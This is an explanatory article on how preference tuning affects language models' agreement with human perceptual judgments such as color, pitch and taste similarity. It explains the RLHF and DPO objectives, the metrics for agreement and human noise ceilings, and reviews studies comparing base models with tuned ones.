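# Preference tuning and agreement with human perceptual judgments

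## The models and the human labels being compared

Preference tuning is a stage of language model training in which developers collect comparisons between pairs of answers, then adjust the model to produce the preferred kind more often. The best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a standard step in making chat assistants. Researchers and companies now give these assistants work that human raters used to do, such as scoring how alike two colors look or labeling the tone of a post. *From Tokens to Agents* (Barolo, 2026) lists data annotation, synthetic data and simulation among the uses of language models in research.

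Preference tuning may not bring a model's judgments any closer to human ones. Tuning selects desired behavior from everything a model could produce, whereas a model standing in for human raters must also reproduce people's mistakes. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) point out in *Direct Preference Optimization* that a developer may want a model to be aware of a misconception that half the population holds, but certainly does not want the model to assert it half the time. Still, people choosing a model to stand in for human raters often assume that tuning improves agreement with human judgments. They also often assume that tuned proprietary models, which users reach only through the owner's service, agree better than open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download.

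### Training stages

Training begins with pretraining, in which a network learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across a very large body of text. The Olmo models are a good example because their developer, the Allen Institute for AI, publishes the data for every stage. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (Walsh, Soldaini and colleagues, 2025) describes a pretraining mix of about 3.9 trillion tokens. Over 95% of it comes from the web, and the rest is code, academic papers, mathematics and encyclopedia articles. Whatever a text-only model learns about colors or sounds at this stage comes from people's descriptions of them. A shorter phase called mid-training, which takes 5–10% of the computation, uses the best web pages again along with curated sources and synthetic mathematics. The result is a base model, which continues text and has not been trained to be helpful.

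However, recent base models may already have been trained on instruction data or other models' output. The mid-training pool for OLMo 2 contains 17 billion tokens of instruction data. In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) deliberately added instructions and written-out reasoning to mid-training to prepare the model for later stages. *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) adds that nobody can rule out that recent base models such as Llama were trained on other models' output, and treats OpenAI's older davinci-002 as relatively free of it. Comparing a recent base model with its tuned version may therefore understate the effect of tuning, since some of that effect is already in the baseline.

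Everything after this point is post-training. It usually starts with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), where the model learns to imitate example answers to example prompts. People wrote many of the early examples. For Olmo 3 Think, the version that reasons at length before answering, Ettinger and colleagues used about 2.3 million examples, most of them with reasoning generated by two other models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1. They report that over 70% of the examples for the smaller model concern mathematics, science or code. The most visible change after SFT is that the model answers a question, where a base model might have continued it with more questions.

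Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, divides preference tuning by RLHF into four steps. First, annotators rank outputs by some criterion, such as harmfulness. Where several people ranked the same output, the developer combines their rankings, for instance by majority rule. The developer then uses the result to build a reward model, a network that scores any possible output. Finally, reinforcement learning adjusts the language model so that high-scoring outputs become more likely. A majority vote discards the minority's view before the language model learns from it. A developer can avoid this by keeping the percentage of annotators on each side, which Coyne argues is better when the aim is to estimate the standards of a varied community.

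Some current pipelines use no human raters at this stage. To improve the reasoning of Olmo 3 Think, Ettinger and colleagues made 200,000 preference pairs, taking each preferred answer from a strong model (Qwen3 32B) and each rejected answer from a much weaker one (Qwen3 0.6B). *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) reports that the Instruct version, which answers directly, has about 260,000 pairs, including some that a GPT model judged. Anthropic has relied on "constitutional AI", in which a model compares answers against written principles. If a model tuned in one of these ways agrees better with people about colors, the preferences of human raters can have contributed only indirectly.

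The last common stage is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The model attempts a problem, an automatic checker compares the attempt with a known solution or runs it against tests, and correct attempts earn reward. Ettinger and colleagues used roughly 100,000 prompts in mathematics, coding, instruction following and general chat. Chat prompts have no answer key, so a language model grades the responses.

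Developers do not always use every stage. Ettinger and colleagues note that the makers of two open reasoning models, OpenThoughts3 and s1, stopped after SFT, and that the makers of SmolLM3 used preference tuning without reinforcement learning. A post-trained model is therefore not necessarily preference-tuned, although studies often use the terms interchangeably.

### The reward objective and its optimum

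RLHF needs a way to turn comparisons into scores. The usual choice, which Rafailov and colleagues also adopt, is the Bradley–Terry model. Let $r(x,y)$ be the reward of answer $y$ to prompt $x$. The probability that a person prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ is

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\Delta}}, \qquad \Delta = r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2).$$

The probability depends only on the difference between the two rewards, and is one half when they are equal. The developer fits the reward model by choosing the parameters that make the recorded human choices most probable.

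Training then looks for a policy $\pi$, meaning a rule that assigns probabilities to answers, which solves

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\,[\,r(x,y)\,] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(y \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\big).$$

The expectation is the average reward of the answers that the policy produces. The second term penalizes the policy for moving away from the starting model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, normally the model after SFT. It uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another, and $\beta$ sets the penalty's weight. Rafailov and colleagues justify the penalty by noting that the reward model is accurate only on answers like those it learned from, and that without the penalty the policy can collapse onto a few high-scoring answers.

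The problem has an exact solution:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right).$$

The formula multiplies each answer's starting probability by $\exp(r/\beta)$ and divides by $Z(x)$ so that the probabilities add up to one. An answer with zero starting probability stays at zero, and two answers with equal reward keep the same ratio. In theory, then, tuning reweights answers the starting model could already produce.

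Together, the two formulas imply that a tuned model may not reproduce the mix of answers a group of people would give. Suppose that 60% of raters prefer the answer "blue" for a patch of teal and 40% prefer "green", and that the starting model gives each answer a probability of one half. Under Bradley–Terry the reward difference is the logarithm of 60/40, so tuning multiplies the odds of "blue" by 1.5 raised to the power $1/\beta$. With $\beta = 1$ the tuned model gives "blue" 60% of the time, matching the raters. With $\beta = 0.1$ it gives "blue" about 98% of the time, so it would score well on agreement with the majority answer but badly on agreement with the full distribution of answers. Real training reaches this optimum only approximately, and real preference data are seldom this simple, but the objective still favors exaggerating the majority's preference when $\beta$ is small.

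Rafailov and colleagues introduced direct preference optimization (DPO), which aims at the same optimum without a separate reward model. They rearrange the solution so that the reward appears as $\beta \log\big(\pi(y \mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$ plus a term that depends only on the prompt. Bradley–Terry uses only differences in reward, so the extra term cancels, leaving a formula for human choices in terms of the language model's own probabilities. Training becomes a classification problem over a fixed set of comparisons. Each update raises the probability of the preferred answer and lowers that of the rejected one, and the update is larger when the model currently ranks the pair incorrectly. *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (2026) argues that the match between the two methods depends on an implicit assumption, so a result for DPO may not fully carry over to RLHF.

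RLVR uses the same kind of training, with the checker's verdict as the reward, but often omits the penalty. Ettinger and colleagues dropped it, citing common practice, and saw no resulting instability. Without the penalty, the solution above no longer applies. The optimum puts all its probability on the highest-scoring answers, regardless of how the starting model distributed its probability, and only practical limits, such as caps on the size of each update, restrain the model.

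### Tuned or untuned, proprietary or open-weight

A model can be preference-tuned whether or not its weights are released, so discussions that contrast "RLHF models" with "open models" conflate two separate properties. Most organizations that release weights also tune their models. Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 31B* page lists both pretrained and instruction-tuned variants of the Gemma 4 family, and DeepSeek offers both for DeepSeek-V4. Alibaba has released no base model for Qwen3 32B, as Ettinger and colleagues note.

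| Model family | Access | Base version available | Post-trained version available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 (Allen Institute for AI) | Open weights, data and checkpoints | Yes | Yes |
| DeepSeek-V4 (DeepSeek) | Open weights | Yes | Yes |
| Gemma 4 (Google DeepMind) | Open weights | Yes | Yes |
| Qwen3 32B (Alibaba) | Open weights | No | Yes |
| GPT-6 (OpenAI) | Proprietary | No | Yes |
| Claude (Anthropic) | Proprietary | No | Yes |
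| Gemini (Google) | Proprietary | No | Yes |

When a model has both a base and a tuned version, users mostly download the tuned one. In May 2026, DeepSeek's page showed about 11,400 downloads for the base version of its larger V4 model and 2.97 million for the post-trained version. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) lists the ten most-downloaded open-weight models in each of seven size classes. Judging by their names, about 54 of the 60 models with a billion parameters or more are post-trained. Base models are more common among the very smallest, and the base version of Llama 3.1 405B had 20.6 million downloads against 3.9 million for the tuned version. Lambert and Brand also warn that automated pipelines and repeated fetches inflate download counts, so these figures are only a rough guide to use.

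OpenAI used to sell access to base models. In *GPT-4 API general availability*, it announced babbage-002 and davinci-002 as replacements for the original GPT-3 base models from January 2024. OpenAI's *Deprecations* page later set 28 September 2026 as the shutdown date for both, and by November neither was on OpenAI's list of upcoming shutdowns. Outside researchers can therefore no longer query an untuned GPT-3-era model through OpenAI's service.

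When a proprietary assistant agrees with people more closely than an open-weight one, the two typically differ in size, pretraining data, tuning data and hidden instructions, and any of these could be responsible. The result may well help someone choose a product, but it isn't enough to establish whether preference tuning caused the difference. The best available test of that is to compare a base model with its own tuned version, because the two share the same architecture and pretraining.

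In a pilot for *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026), four commercial models judged whether short German chat messages were written by people or AI. Each model labeled at most 16% of the AI-written messages as AI, whatever the prompt wording. Human participants in a separate experiment could tell the two apart fairly well. None of the four models has a public base version, so the pilot cannot show whether tuning caused the failure. Laubrock then compared six open-weight base models with their post-trained versions. On average, post-training made the models worse at telling human from AI text. It improved their judgments of whether negated statements are true, a task that several base models had done poorly. Both tasks have correct answers, so these results concern accuracy rather than agreement with people, but they give reason not to expect tuning to affect every judgment the same way.

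Even a comparison between matched base and final models combines the effects of SFT, preference tuning and RLVR. Separating them requires checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved at the end of each stage. Laubrock had these for two of the six models, and in both the change in authorship judgments occurred during SFT. Someone with only the base and final versions might have attributed the change to RLHF. The Olmo 3 release allows finer comparisons. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* uses 13 checkpoints that share one 7-billion-parameter base. Comparing the Think model after SFT with the same model after DPO isolates the preference stage. A further set of Olmo models went straight from the base to reinforcement learning, which shows the effect of that method without prior SFT or preference tuning. Most studies of human-like judgment compare only a base model with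 a finished assistant, so their results can show an effect of post-training but not how much of it is due to preference tuning.

### Three kinds of human label

A perceptual judgment is a person's report of how something looks, sounds, tastes, smells or feels, or of how similar two such things seem. For example, a participant might rate the similarity of an orange patch and a red patch as 5 out of 7. No one else can correct that rating, because it describes the participant's own experience.

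A category label puts an item into a class, as when an annotator marks a post as sarcastic. These labels depend heavily on conventions and instructions. Coyne distinguishes labels that are evidence of a fact from labels that are evidence of what a community believes, and the wording of the question can change which kind an annotator gives. For example, annotators may give their own opinion when asked "Is this offensive?" but predict other people's opinions when asked whether most people would find it offensive.

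A preference between answers is a choice of the better of two responses, for example the clearer of two explanations of why the sky is blue. In Coyne's account, such a choice can settle how the system should behave without being evidence about anything.

Preference tuning trains a model on choices between answers. These choices are sometimes closely related to category labels. Annotators who rank replies by harmfulness use much the same sense of offense as annotators who label hostile posts, so some transfer would be unsurprising. The choices are much less related to perceptual judgments, since a rater who prefers one explanation of the sky's color to another conveys almost nothing about how close orange looks to red. If tuning changes a model's color ratings, it probably does so indirectly, such as by making the model better at following the instruction to give a number from 1 to 7, or by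 changing how it uses what it learned in pretraining.

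## How agreement with human judgments is measured

Whether tuning appears to bring a model closer to people depends partly on the measure. Suppose this time that the base model already matches people on the earlier patch of teal, calling it blue 60% of the time and green 40%, while the tuned version calls it blue 95% of the time. A score based only on the most common answer would be the same for both models, but one that compares the full split of answers would be better for the base model.

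A small difference in reward can produce this shift. The odds of "blue" are 60/40 = 1.5 for the base model and 95/5 = 19 for the tuned one. Since tuning at the RLHF optimum multiplies the odds by $\exp(\Delta/\beta)$, where $\beta$ is the penalty weight, the reward gap $\Delta$ between the answers is

$$\Delta = \beta \ln\frac{19}{1.5} \approx 2.54\,\beta.$$

With $\beta = 0.1$ the gap is about 0.25. Under the Bradley–Terry model, that corresponds to raters who prefer "blue" only 56% of the time.

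### Majority labels

Accuracy is the share of items on which the model's answer matches the label most annotators chose. Every item counts equally, whether annotators split 51/49 or agreed unanimously. Accuracy can also be high for a useless model when one label is common. If the majority label is "inoffensive" for 90% of posts, a model that labels every post inoffensive is 90% accurate.

Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

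$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}.$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected if the model and the annotators assigned labels independently, each at their usual rates. For the model that labels everything inoffensive, both are 0.9, so kappa is zero.

F1 concentrates on one label, such as "offensive". Precision $P$ is the share of posts the model calls offensive that people also call offensive. Recall $R$ is the share of posts people call offensive that the model finds. F1 combines them as

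$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R},$$

and gives no credit for inoffensive posts that the model labels correctly. Ni, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?*, compute it after converting human and model proportions to yes or no at a threshold of one half. This conversion makes 60/40 and 95/5 identical.

Agreement with the majority also depends on how reliably a model follows the answer format. Suppose a base model has learned the majority answer to every two-choice question but responds at random on 40% of trials because it hasn't learned the format. Half of its random responses will match the majority by chance, so its agreement is 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 80%. If tuning teaches it the format and nothing else, its agreement rises to 100%. This 20-point gain is useful to anyone who needs labels, but it doesn't show that the model has learned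 anything new about how people see colors.

### Average ratings and similarity structure

For numerical ratings, researchers usually average the human ratings of each item and correlate the averages with the model's ratings. With $h_i$ for the human average and $m_i$ for the model's rating of item $i$, Pearson's correlation is

$$r = \frac{\sum_i (h_i-\bar h)(m_i-\bar m)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (h_i-\bar h)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i (m_i-\bar m)^2}}.$$

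Adding two points to every model rating or compressing the ratings evenly into half the scale leaves $r$ unchanged. The measure also doesn't capture disagreement between people, since an average of 4 can mean that everyone answered 4 or that half answered 1 and half answered 7.

Some studies also use correlation for choices. *CogGym* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) pairs the proportion of people choosing each option with the proportion of model runs choosing it, and reports the squared correlation, $R^2$. A high correlation can hide a lot of sharpening. If 60%, 70% and 80% of people call three color patches blue, and a base model reproduces those figures, the reward gap of 2.54β moves the model's proportions to 95%, 96.7% and 98.1%. The tuned model has lost nearly all the disagreement, but its proportions still correlate with the human ones at 0.997.

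Representational similarity analysis (RSA) correlates the relations between items. Marjieh, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023) use a method of this kind in *Large language models predict human sensory judgments across six modalities*. They put similarity ratings for every pair of stimuli in two tables, one for people and one for the model, and correlate the tables. Each pair counts once, so fourteen colors give 91 pairs. Rotating a model's color wheel halfway, so that red took the place of cyan, would not change its score, because the distances between colors would stay the same.

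For color names, Marjieh and colleagues instead use the adjusted Rand index. It counts the pairs of colors that people and the model both put under one name or both put under different names, then corrects for chance as kappa does. This lets them compare naming across languages, but a model that swapped the words "blue" and "green" throughout would get the same score.

Procrustes $R^2$ compares maps in which similar items lie close together. Studdiford, Rogers and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in LLMs*, build a 30-dimensional map of 128 everyday objects for each model from its answers to questions about which of two objects is more like a third. They then rotate, resize and shift the model's map to fit the human one as closely as possible. If $h_i$ is an object's position on the human map and $\hat m_i$ its position on the fitted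 model map,

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_i \lVert h_i-\hat m_i\rVert^2}{\sum_i \lVert h_i-\bar h\rVert^2}.$$

The score therefore ignores orientation, overall size and location. Studdiford and colleagues found that the score correlated highly with RSA across their models. Neither measure shows how often people disagreed about a particular comparison.

### Individual answers and their distribution

Negative log-likelihood (NLL) measures how well a model predicts the answers that individual people gave. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026), in *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, give a model the transcript of a participant's session in an experiment and record the probability it assigns to each of the participant's responses. If $y_i$ is a response and $x_i$ is everything before it in the transcript, then

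$$\mathrm{NLL} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln q(y_i \mid x_i).$$

A lower negative log-likelihood (NLL) means better agreement. For a response of several tokens, the NLL is computed from the sum of the tokens' log-probabilities. On the teal patch, a model that gives "blue" with probability $q$ has an expected NLL of $-0.6\ln q - 0.4\ln(1-q)$, which is about 0.67 for the base model and 1.23 for the tuned one. The tuned model does worse than a coin flip, which would score 0.69, because it gave only a 5% chance to an answer that 40% of people chose.

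The lowest possible score is usually above zero. On this item, no model can get below 0.67 unless it can tell which people will say "green", for example from their earlier answers. The minimum differs between tasks, which makes raw scores hard to compare. *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (2026) rescales the score as $(\ln k - \mathrm{NLL})/\ln k$, where $k$ is the number of options, so that chance is 0 and predicting every answer correctly with certainty is 1. On this scale, the base model scores 0.03 and the tuned model scores −0.77.

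A model can have a poor NLL because it favors the wrong answer or merely because it is too confident in the right one. Binz and colleagues therefore also measured accuracy, which sharpening alone would not change, and found that it fell too.

Other measures compare the two distributions directly. Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto (2024), in *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models*, use total variation distance,

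$$\mathrm{TV} = \frac{1}{2}\sum_k |p_k - q_k|,$$

where $p_k$ and $q_k$ are the human and model proportions for option $k$. The distance is 0 for the base model and 0.35 for the tuned one. Total variation treats the options as unordered, so on a seven-point scale, mistaking a 6 for a 7 costs as much as mistaking it for a 1. For sliders, Wu and colleagues instead use the earth mover's distance, which counts how far along the scale the answers would have to move. None of these distances shows whether a model can predict which person gives which answer.

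Small groups of annotators also make the human distribution uncertain. If opinion in the population is split 50/50, five annotators will divide three to two about 62% of the time. A model that correctly gives 50/50 would then be marked down for missing a 60/40 split that arose by chance.

Ni and colleagues add a measure of whether a model recognizes which items divide people. For a yes-or-no label, the variance of the answers is $p(1-p)$, which is largest at an even split. They correlate human and model variance across items:

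$$\mathrm{VarCorr} = \mathrm{Corr}\big(p_i(1-p_i),\ \hat p_i(1-\hat p_i)\big).$$

A model's predicted variance can correlate well with the variance in human judgments even when its predicted proportions are wrong. If 40% and 50% of people say yes to two items and the model predicts 10% and 20%, the correlation is perfect, although the model greatly understates the disagreement. Predicting 80% when the true proportion is 20% also gives exactly the right variance.

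These are the scores of five possible models on the teal patch, where the human variance is 0.24:

| Model's blue/green split | Top answer matches majority | One sampled answer matches majority | Expected NLL | Total variation | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60/40 (base) | Yes | 60% | 0.67 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 50/50 (coin flip) | Tie | 50% | 0.69 | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| 40/60 (reversed) | No | 40% | 0.75 | 0.20 | 0.24 |
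| 80/20 (random on 40% of trials) | Yes | 80% | 0.78 | 0.20 | 0.16 |
| 95/5 (tuned) | Yes | 95% | 1.23 | 0.35 | 0.05 |

The model with the wrong majority answer scores better than the tuned model on both NLL and total variation. The model that responds at random on 40% of trials would match the majority more often if it learned the format, but its NLL on this item would get worse. A model that always answered "blue" would have an infinite NLL, because it would assign zero probability to an answer that some people chose.

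### Human reliability

Average human ratings contain noise, so even a perfect model's correlation with them would be below 1. To estimate the noise, researchers randomly split the raters into two groups, average each group's ratings for each item, and correlate the two sets of averages. They repeat this for many splits. *Exploring Multimodal Perception in Large Language Models Through Perceptual Strength Ratings* (2025), for example, uses 1,000 splits into two groups of ten raters.

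The result understates the reliability of the full average. As *Accuracy of Noise Ceiling Estimators for Brain Scores* (2026) explains, an average over half the measurements contains twice as much noise. The Spearman–Brown formula corrects for this by converting the half-against-half correlation $r_{1/2}$ into the reliability of the full average:

$$r_{\text{full}} = \frac{2r_{1/2}}{1+r_{1/2}}.$$

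The value $r_{\text{full}}$ is the correlation expected between the full human average and the average of a second group of the same size. A model that gave every item its true value would have a higher expected correlation with the human average, $\sqrt{r_{\text{full}}}$, because its ratings would contain no noise. This higher value is known as the noise ceiling.

*Caption-Mediated Perceived-Safety Estimation for Pedestrian Routing* (2026) shows how far apart these figures can be. People rated how safe streets looked in images, with an average of 7.4 ratings per image. The two halves of the ratings correlated at 0.356, which gives a reliability of 0.525 and, by the formula, a ceiling of about 0.72 (the paper reports 0.737). The reliability of a single rating was 0.138. A model that correlated with the average rating at 0.45 would exceed the correlation between halves but fall well below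 the ceiling.

A model can correlate with average ratings better than one half of the raters does with the other, because both halves are noisier than the full average and the model adds no rater noise. GPT-4's similarity ratings for spoken consonants correlated with human averages at 0.57, while Marjieh and colleagues put the split-half reliability at 0.46. They describe this as on par with human performance. GPT-4 is still below the highest correlation a model could be expected to reach, which is 0.79 if the 0.46 is not corrected for each half having fewer raters, and 0.68 if it is.

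The same reasoning applies to individual raters. *Adding LLMs to the psycholinguistic norming toolbox* (Conde, Grandury and colleagues, 2025), a guide to collecting word ratings from models, notes that models sometimes track the human average better than individual people do, and suggests that they may capture part of the "wisdom of the crowd". Such a model could replace one rater without making the average much worse, but it would not necessarily resemble any one person.

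Studies use different human benchmarks, which can change the apparent result. Wu and colleagues correct the split-half correlation and then square it to match their use of $R^2$. *SCRIBE* (2026) uses the noise ceiling. RSA studies often report a range, as *Topological Representational Similarity Analysis in Brains and Beyond* (2024) describes. The upper bound compares each participant with a group average that includes that participant, and the lower bound leaves the participant out of the average.

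A model's answers can be noisy too, so averaging ten answers from one model and using a single answer from another would favor the first, even if the two were equally good. *Non-identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks* (2026) allows for this noise by lowering the ceiling to the square root of the product of human and model reliability.

### Elicitation

Elicitation is how researchers get a judgment from a model. Base and tuned models often need different prompts, so a comparison between them can mix the effect of training with the effect of the prompt.

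Chat templates can affect comparisons between base and tuned models. A template adds markers that show where each turn in a conversation begins and ends, and tuned models are trained with these markers. Yet Binz and colleagues found that tuned models predicted human responses worse with their default templates than without them, especially in the Qwen3 family. They left the templates out of their main comparison, so the disadvantage they report for tuned models does not come from the templates. A study that used templates only for the tuned models would have found a larger disadvantage. Studdiford and colleagues added "Answer:" to the prompt for base models and used instruction templates where appropriate, so some of the difference they found between base and tuned models could come from how well each format worked.

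Worked examples in the prompt can teach a base model the format without any tuning. Marjieh and colleagues included three pairs of stimuli with human ratings because the models did not reliably return numbers without them. In the random-response case, such examples could raise the base model's score from 80% to 100% without changing the tuned model's score, which would remove all of the apparent benefit of tuning. Examples also show how people use the scale. Conde and colleagues warn that without them a model may keep its ratings between 2 and 4. But Ni and colleagues found that examples made predictions of disagreement better for hate speech and worse for preferences between chatbot answers.

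Sampling adds noise, which affects a model with spread-out answers more than a confident one. If a researcher draws ten answers about the teal patch and takes the most common, the 60/40 model returns "blue" only 63% of the time and produces a tie another 20% of the time, while the 95/5 model returns "blue" almost every time. Reading the probabilities directly would show that both models favor "blue". Lower temperature settings also concentrate the samples on the most likely answer. At zero, both models would return "blue" every time, apart from small technical variations.

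Conde and colleagues recommend averaging a model's possible ratings, weighted by their probabilities, when those probabilities are available. If a model assigns probabilities of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.4 to ratings of 3, 4 and 5, the weighted average is 4.3, whereas the most likely rating is 4.

Researchers can also prompt a model for the percentage of people who would choose each answer. The model then predicts a group's answers instead of answering as a participant. Meister and colleagues tested five post-trained models on survey opinions and interest in books. Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4 nearly tied for first when they gave percentages. When the models instead generated 30 simulated answers, GPT-4 came first and Opus fell to fourth.

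Raw probabilities ranked the models differently. Among the three models for which Meister and colleagues report them, GPT-4 came last, and all three did worse than a uniform guess. Flattening the probabilities with a temperature adjustment moved GPT-4 to first, so its raw probabilities held useful information about people's opinions but were too concentrated. The preferred method also depends on the measure. Ni and colleagues found that stated percentages predicted disagreement better, but sampled answers were better for the majority label.

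Not every method works with every model. Meister and colleagues left out smaller models because they were poor at writing sequences of simulated answers, and a base model may also be poor at producing a table of percentages. Calculating NLL requires the probability the model assigns to the answer a person gave. Open-weight models always provide this, as Conde and colleagues note, but a proprietary service may not. Studies that include proprietary models therefore often rely on sampled or stated answers, and their results are not directly comparable with likelihood scores for open-weight models.

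## Text models rating colors, sounds, tastes and other sensory qualities

Researchers can ask a text model to judge a color, tone or flavor described in words or numbers. Marjieh and colleagues did this for six sensory domains in work that began in 2023 and was published in a journal in 2024, and several later studies build on their method. Marjieh's team compared three OpenAI models, which they call GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. All three had already been preference-tuned, so the results show how well some early tuned models agreed with people, but not what the tuning contributed.

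### Similarity ratings in six domains

Each prompt began with a sentence about the data and a question, such as how similar two colors are on a scale from 0 to 1. Next came three example pairs with their human ratings, followed by the pair for the model to rate. Each model rated every pair ten times, and the researchers averaged the answers. Colors appeared as the hex codes used on web pages (#FF0000 is red), consonants as phonetic symbols, and flavors and instruments only as names.

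The first preprint, *What Language Reveals about Perception* (Marjieh, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023), covered only GPT-3. The table shows the preprint's correlations with human data beside the best ones from the journal version. The two pitch figures are not strictly comparable, because the preprint used 186 listeners and the journal version used 55.

| Domain | What the model received | Human data | GPT-3, first preprint | Best model, journal version | Human reliability |
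|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pitch | 25 tones, in hertz | Ratings | 0.70 | 0.92 (GPT-4) | 0.95 |
| Loudness | 8 tones, in decibels | Confusions | 0.78 | 0.89 (GPT-3.5) | Not given |
| Color | 14 hex codes | Ratings | 0.75 | 0.84 (GPT-4) | Not given |
| Consonants | Phonetic symbols | Ratings | 0.34 | 0.57 (GPT-4) | 0.63 |
| Taste | 10 flavor names | Confusions | 0.22 | 0.54 (GPT-3.5) | Not given |
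| Timbre | 12 instrument names | Ratings | 0.42 | 0.42 (GPT-3.5) | Not given |

Marjieh and colleagues collected new human data for pitch and consonants, so the models could not have seen those ratings in training. Only these two domains have a reliability figure. For consonants, the journal version gives a reliability of 0.63, the corrected form of the 0.46 mentioned earlier, which puts the ceiling for GPT-4's 0.57 at 0.79. GPT-4 comes much closer to its ceiling on pitch, which is about 0.97.

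For loudness and taste, the human data are not similarity ratings at all. They record how often people mistook one stimulus for another. If $p_{xy}$ is the share of trials on which people took stimulus $x$ for $y$, the similarity is

$$s_{xy} = \sqrt{\frac{p_{xy}\,p_{yx}}{p_{xx}\,p_{yy}}}.$$

If people identify each of two flavors correctly 60% of the time and mistake each for the other 20% of the time, the similarity is 0.33. A model could accurately predict how similar people consider two flavors and still be bad at predicting how often people confuse them, which may account for some of the low taste scores.

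The high loudness score is less impressive than it looks because the model received the loudness of each tone as a number, and subtracting one number from another would already give a fair guess at how alike two tones sound. The eight tones also span only 3.5 decibels and make 28 pairs of different tones, and the prompt included the human values for two of those pairs. The narrow confidence intervals in the journal version (0.87 to 0.91 for loudness) don't show how well the result would generalize to other tones or listeners, because the researchers calculated them by resampling only the model's answers.

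The ratings also reproduced some known features of human perception. Notes generally sound less alike the further apart they are, but listeners hear two notes an octave apart as especially similar. The models also rated notes exactly one octave apart as especially similar. When the researchers mapped GPT-4's color ratings, with similar colors close together, the colors formed the familiar wheel. GPT-3's consonant map was orderly too, but it arranged consonants by where in the mouth people produce them. It put "m" and "n" far apart, since one uses the lips and the other the tongue, though the two sound very alike to listeners. Facts about speech production are easy to find in text, and they seem to have made the model's consonant ratings less like those of listeners.

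### What changed between GPT versions

The first preprint identifies the GPT-3 model in this comparison, which a reader might assume was untuned, as text-davinci-003. OpenAI had trained that model by RLHF, according to Scale AI's *How Much Better is OpenAI’s Newest GPT-3 Model?* OpenAI's model index, as Yutong relayed it on Microsoft's Learn site, places text-davinci-003 in the GPT-3.5 series. It descends from the base model code-davinci-002 by way of text-davinci-002. Giving code-davinci-002 the same color and pitch prompts would have been much closer to a test of tuning.

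Jan Leike, then an alignment researcher at OpenAI, said text-davinci-003 scored higher on human preference ratings "without being fundamentally more capable" than its base model, The Decoder reported. That would fit with tuning adding little knowledge of colors or sounds, but it's a general remark and not a measurement of that knowledge.

The later models differ from text-davinci-003 in size, training data and tuning at once. The researchers also queried GPT-3 through OpenAI's text-completion service and the other two models through its chat service. Scores did not rise steadily with each newer model. On colors, GPT-4 beat the average of the other models by 0.15, which puts that average at 0.69. If GPT-3's score was still 0.75, as in the preprint, GPT-3.5 scored only about 0.63. GPT-4 also did no better on loudness or timbre.

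GPT-4 could process images as well as text, but its gain on colors was no larger than its gains on pitch and taste, so Marjieh and colleagues attribute the improvement to richer text training. In supplementary tests, they also ran the instruction-tuned version of Mistral 7B, an open-weight model. GPT-4 was still among the top two models in five of the six domains, but this comparison has no base model either.

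### Color naming in base and tuned models

In a second experiment, Marjieh and colleagues asked people and models to name the 330 color chips of the World Color Survey, a standard set for comparing color words across languages. Both chose from the same 15 names, which GPT-4 had supplied. In English, agreement between models and people, measured by the adjusted Rand index, was 0.39 for GPT-3, 0.50 for GPT-3.5 and 0.59 for GPT-4. The same human data agreed at 0.73 with an earlier laboratory study by Lindsey and Brown, even though that study used different color terms and controlled the display more carefully. GPT-4 therefore agreed with people less than the two groups of people agreed with each other. One reason is that "turquoise" was GPT-4's most common name for 46 chips, but people's most common name for only 15.

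GPT-4's answers changed with the language of the prompt in a human-like way. Russian has separate basic words for dark blue (*sinij*) and light blue (*goluboj*), and GPT-4 used both when asked in Russian. However, it called only 18 chips *sinij*, compared with 29 for Russian speakers. The three models scored 0.35, 0.50 and 0.54 in Russian.

Imel and Zaslavsky (2025), in *Evolution and Compression in LLMs*, come closest to the comparison that the GPT studies lack. They gave the 330 chips to 39 models from six families (Gemini, Gemma 3, Llama 3, Qwen 2.5, Olmo 2 and GPT-2), with both base and instruction-tuned versions among them. Text models received each color as three numbers for its red, green and blue content. To compare the resulting names with those of English speakers, the researchers used a score based on shared information,

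$$1-\mathrm{NID} = \frac{I(X;Y)}{\max\{H(X),\,H(Y)\}},$$

where NID is the normalized information distance. $H(X)$ and $H(Y)$ measure how much variety there is in the human and model names, and $I(X;Y)$ measures how much one set of names reveals about the other. Suppose people divide the chips evenly among four names, which takes two bits of information. A model that merges the four categories into two equal pairs has captured one of those bits and scores 0.5. A model that calls everything green scores zero.

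Among these models, larger models and instruction-tuned models agreed more closely with English color naming. Many models used simpler naming systems than English speakers do, though the tuned ones generally made more distinctions. For the open-weight models, the researchers measured the probability of each permitted color name as a continuation of the prompt, so a base model could not score lower by rambling or inventing a name. The tuned models' advantage therefore did not come just from giving valid answers more often.

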